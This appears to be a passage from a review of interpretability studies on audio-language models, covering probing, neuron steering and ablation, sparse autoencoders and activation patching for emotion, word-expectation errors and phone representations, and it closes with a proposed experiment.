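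In their other study, on the gap between what a probe reads and what a model answers, Peng and Nuchged tested whether the information a probe can read affects the answer. They chose four directions that let a probe read emotion but lie outside the directions that set the answer options' scores. They replaced a clip's values along these four directions with values from a matched clip that expressed another emotion. This changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than replacing values along four random directions. Replacing values along the directions that do set the scores changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than replacing values along random ones.

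So a probe can detect a signal accurately even when altering that signal has little effect. The result applies to four directions at one layer, and emotion may be spread over more. In Qwen2-Audio, the same kind of replacement had its largest effect at layer 20, where it moved the final scores towards the other clip's emotion but rarely changed the answer.

### Neurons shared by sound and text

A researcher can also alter individual neurons instead of a direction. Here a neuron is one number inside a feed-forward block, the part of a Transformer layer that processes each position separately. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same idea in both sound and writing. For "angry", they ranked neurons by how much more active each one was for angry voices than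 for other voices. They ranked the neurons again using sentences such as "The speaker feels angry" and kept those near the top of both lists.

They used only the written sentences to calculate how to steer these neurons. To steer towards "happy", for example, they took the neurons' average activity for sentences about happiness and subtracted their average activity for sentences about another emotion. They applied this difference while the model processed a recording of that other emotion. As a control, they steered five random sets of neurons, each the same size as the original set.

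The chosen neurons beat the random sets for 42 of 72 labels. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-Omni (18 of 24) and Audio Flamingo 3 (17 of 24) but weaker in DeSTA2.5-Audio (7 of 24), which also receives a written transcript of any speech. For silent input, steering could raise the share of "happy" answers from Qwen2.5-Omni from 20% to 100%. The best random set reached 45%, so the control is necessary because much of the apparent success of steering can come from disturbing the model at all. Since silence contains no emotion, the result shows that steering can control the answer, not that it helps the model detect emotion better.

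Removing neurons tests whether the model needs them. Lin and colleagues set more and more neurons to zero and recorded when accuracy fell by more than a tenth and stayed down. The table shows how many neurons they had to remove before this happened, both on the task the neurons belonged to and on the other three tasks.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, same task | Qwen2.5-Omni, other tasks | DeSTA2.5-Audio, same task | DeSTA2.5-Audio, other tasks |
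|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,745 | 36,014 | 5,973 | 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 | 71,812 | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 | 264,115 | 317 | 93,948 |
| Language | 3,817 | 107,461 | 5,430 | 5,430 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing about 1,600 emotion neurons damages emotion recognition long before it damages other tasks. Removing animal or language neurons from DeSTA2.5-Audio shows no such difference. Across these two models and Audio Flamingo 3, removal was selective in ten of the twelve combinations of model and attribute, though one of the ten, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, held up in only 39% of resampled tests. Comparing unrelated tasks in this way is a stronger check for side effects than most steering studies include.

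### Features that nobody chose beforehand

Lin and colleagues had to decide in advance which labels to look for. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) instead trained sparse autoencoders on layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio, using about 108,000 clips of general sound and 10,000 of emotional speech. Aparin and colleagues had applied the same kind of network to speech encoders.

The naming method first ranks audio clips by a feature's average activity multiplied by the share of positions where it is active. It keeps features whose top clips are similar according to a separate audio model. Another large audio-language model captions the top four clips, and a text model summarises what the captions have in common. Expert listeners rated 50 of the resulting names 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.1 for names given to the model's raw activations.

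Raising a feature's value changed answers as intended for 75% of clips when the target change was neutral to happy, 68% for sad to happy, 61% for female to male and 47% for happy to angry. Altering raw activations instead did so for 4% to 13% of clips. Faisal and colleagues don't report whether unrelated answers also changed, so these figures measure how strong the effect is but not how specific.

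The naming method would probably miss phones even if the autoencoder had found them. The clips that most activate a feature for the sound "l" could be a weather report and an argument. These clips would not resemble each other overall, and their captions would not mention the "l" sound.

### "White lice"

The experiment that comes closest to testing individual speech sounds (phones) in heard speech alters whole components of the network. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, synthesised 700 sentences in which one word is unexpected but sounds like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

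For these errors, they replaced the output of one component at a time, such as the attention in a given layer, with the output it produces when the input is white noise. The model then often wrote the word the voice had actually pronounced.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 136 of 153 (89%) | 176 of 251 (70%) |
| By patching the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| By patching the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

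Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains information about which words are likely, and that this information can override the sound. This is plausible because they could also use probes on the encoder's upper layers to distinguish categories of words, such as fruit and clothing.

However, the high counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sentence appears to count as corrected if any one of many patches worked. Whisper's encoder has 64 components to patch, an attention and a feed-forward component in each of its 32 layers. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of changing a close decision between "rice" and "lice", at least one would succeed for 86% of sentences. Applying the same patches to sentences that the models had transcribed correctly would show how often they introduce errors.

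In another experiment in the same study, Glazer and colleagues found a much more specific component. They collected 102 recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat a phrase over and over, which it sometimes does. Patching the decoder's attention to the encoder in layer 23 stopped 76% of the repetitions, and altering a single head in layer 18 stopped 78%. Changes to the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward components had no measurable effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.

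### Has anyone altered the phones?

Researchers have altered signals for sound events, their order, emotion, speaker gender and spoken language in LALMs, as well as components that affect which word a model writes. No published study appears to have altered phone information from heard speech in an LALM's language-model layers. Rahul and colleagues, who found phones highly readable in Gemma 4 12B, leave such tests to future work.

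The closest case uses written text rather than audio. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) altered the internal states of the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni, and of its text-only relative Qwen2.5-7B, while the models read Chinese characters. One prompt asked for a character that begins with the same consonant as *ji*. Ji and colleagues compared the states for characters whose pronunciations differ only in beginning with l or j, averaged the differences, and added the result to the state for *ji*. This made characters beginning with l more likely answers.

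Steering the text-only model toward a different sound gave the target a peak advantage over the original that averaged 0.52 for first consonants, 0.40 for the rest of the syllable and only 0.16 for tone (0 means the two were equally likely). Yet a probe could easily decode tone, even from the input embeddings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes decoded all three properties better than in the text-only model, but steering the consonants and vowels had less effect. These states encode how a character is normally pronounced and contain no record of a speaker, so the result can't be applied to sounds in a recording.

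Text-only models show similar effects in English. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), steering along one direction reversed the choice between "a" and "an" in up to 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (2026) altered a speech encoder's states along the voicing direction and turned them back into sound. Pushing a [b] away from voicing made the voicing start later, as in a [p]. So researchers have altered phone information in encoders and pronunciation knowledge in language models, but not the stage in between, where an LALM's language model handles phones it receives as sound.

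The experiment looks feasible. A speech synthesiser could produce "tell" and "dell" with the same voice and timing, so that only the first consonant differs. A researcher would run both recordings through Gemma 4 12B, copy the states at the d and a position or two on either side into the run on "tell", and check whether the model writes "dell". Repeating this at each layer would show up to which layer the consonant at those positions still affects the transcript. Copying states from a second recording of "tell" would reveal any damage caused by the copying itself. The other words in the sentence should stay the same. Testing the dark l would require a model trained to write phones, such as Shi and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Omni.
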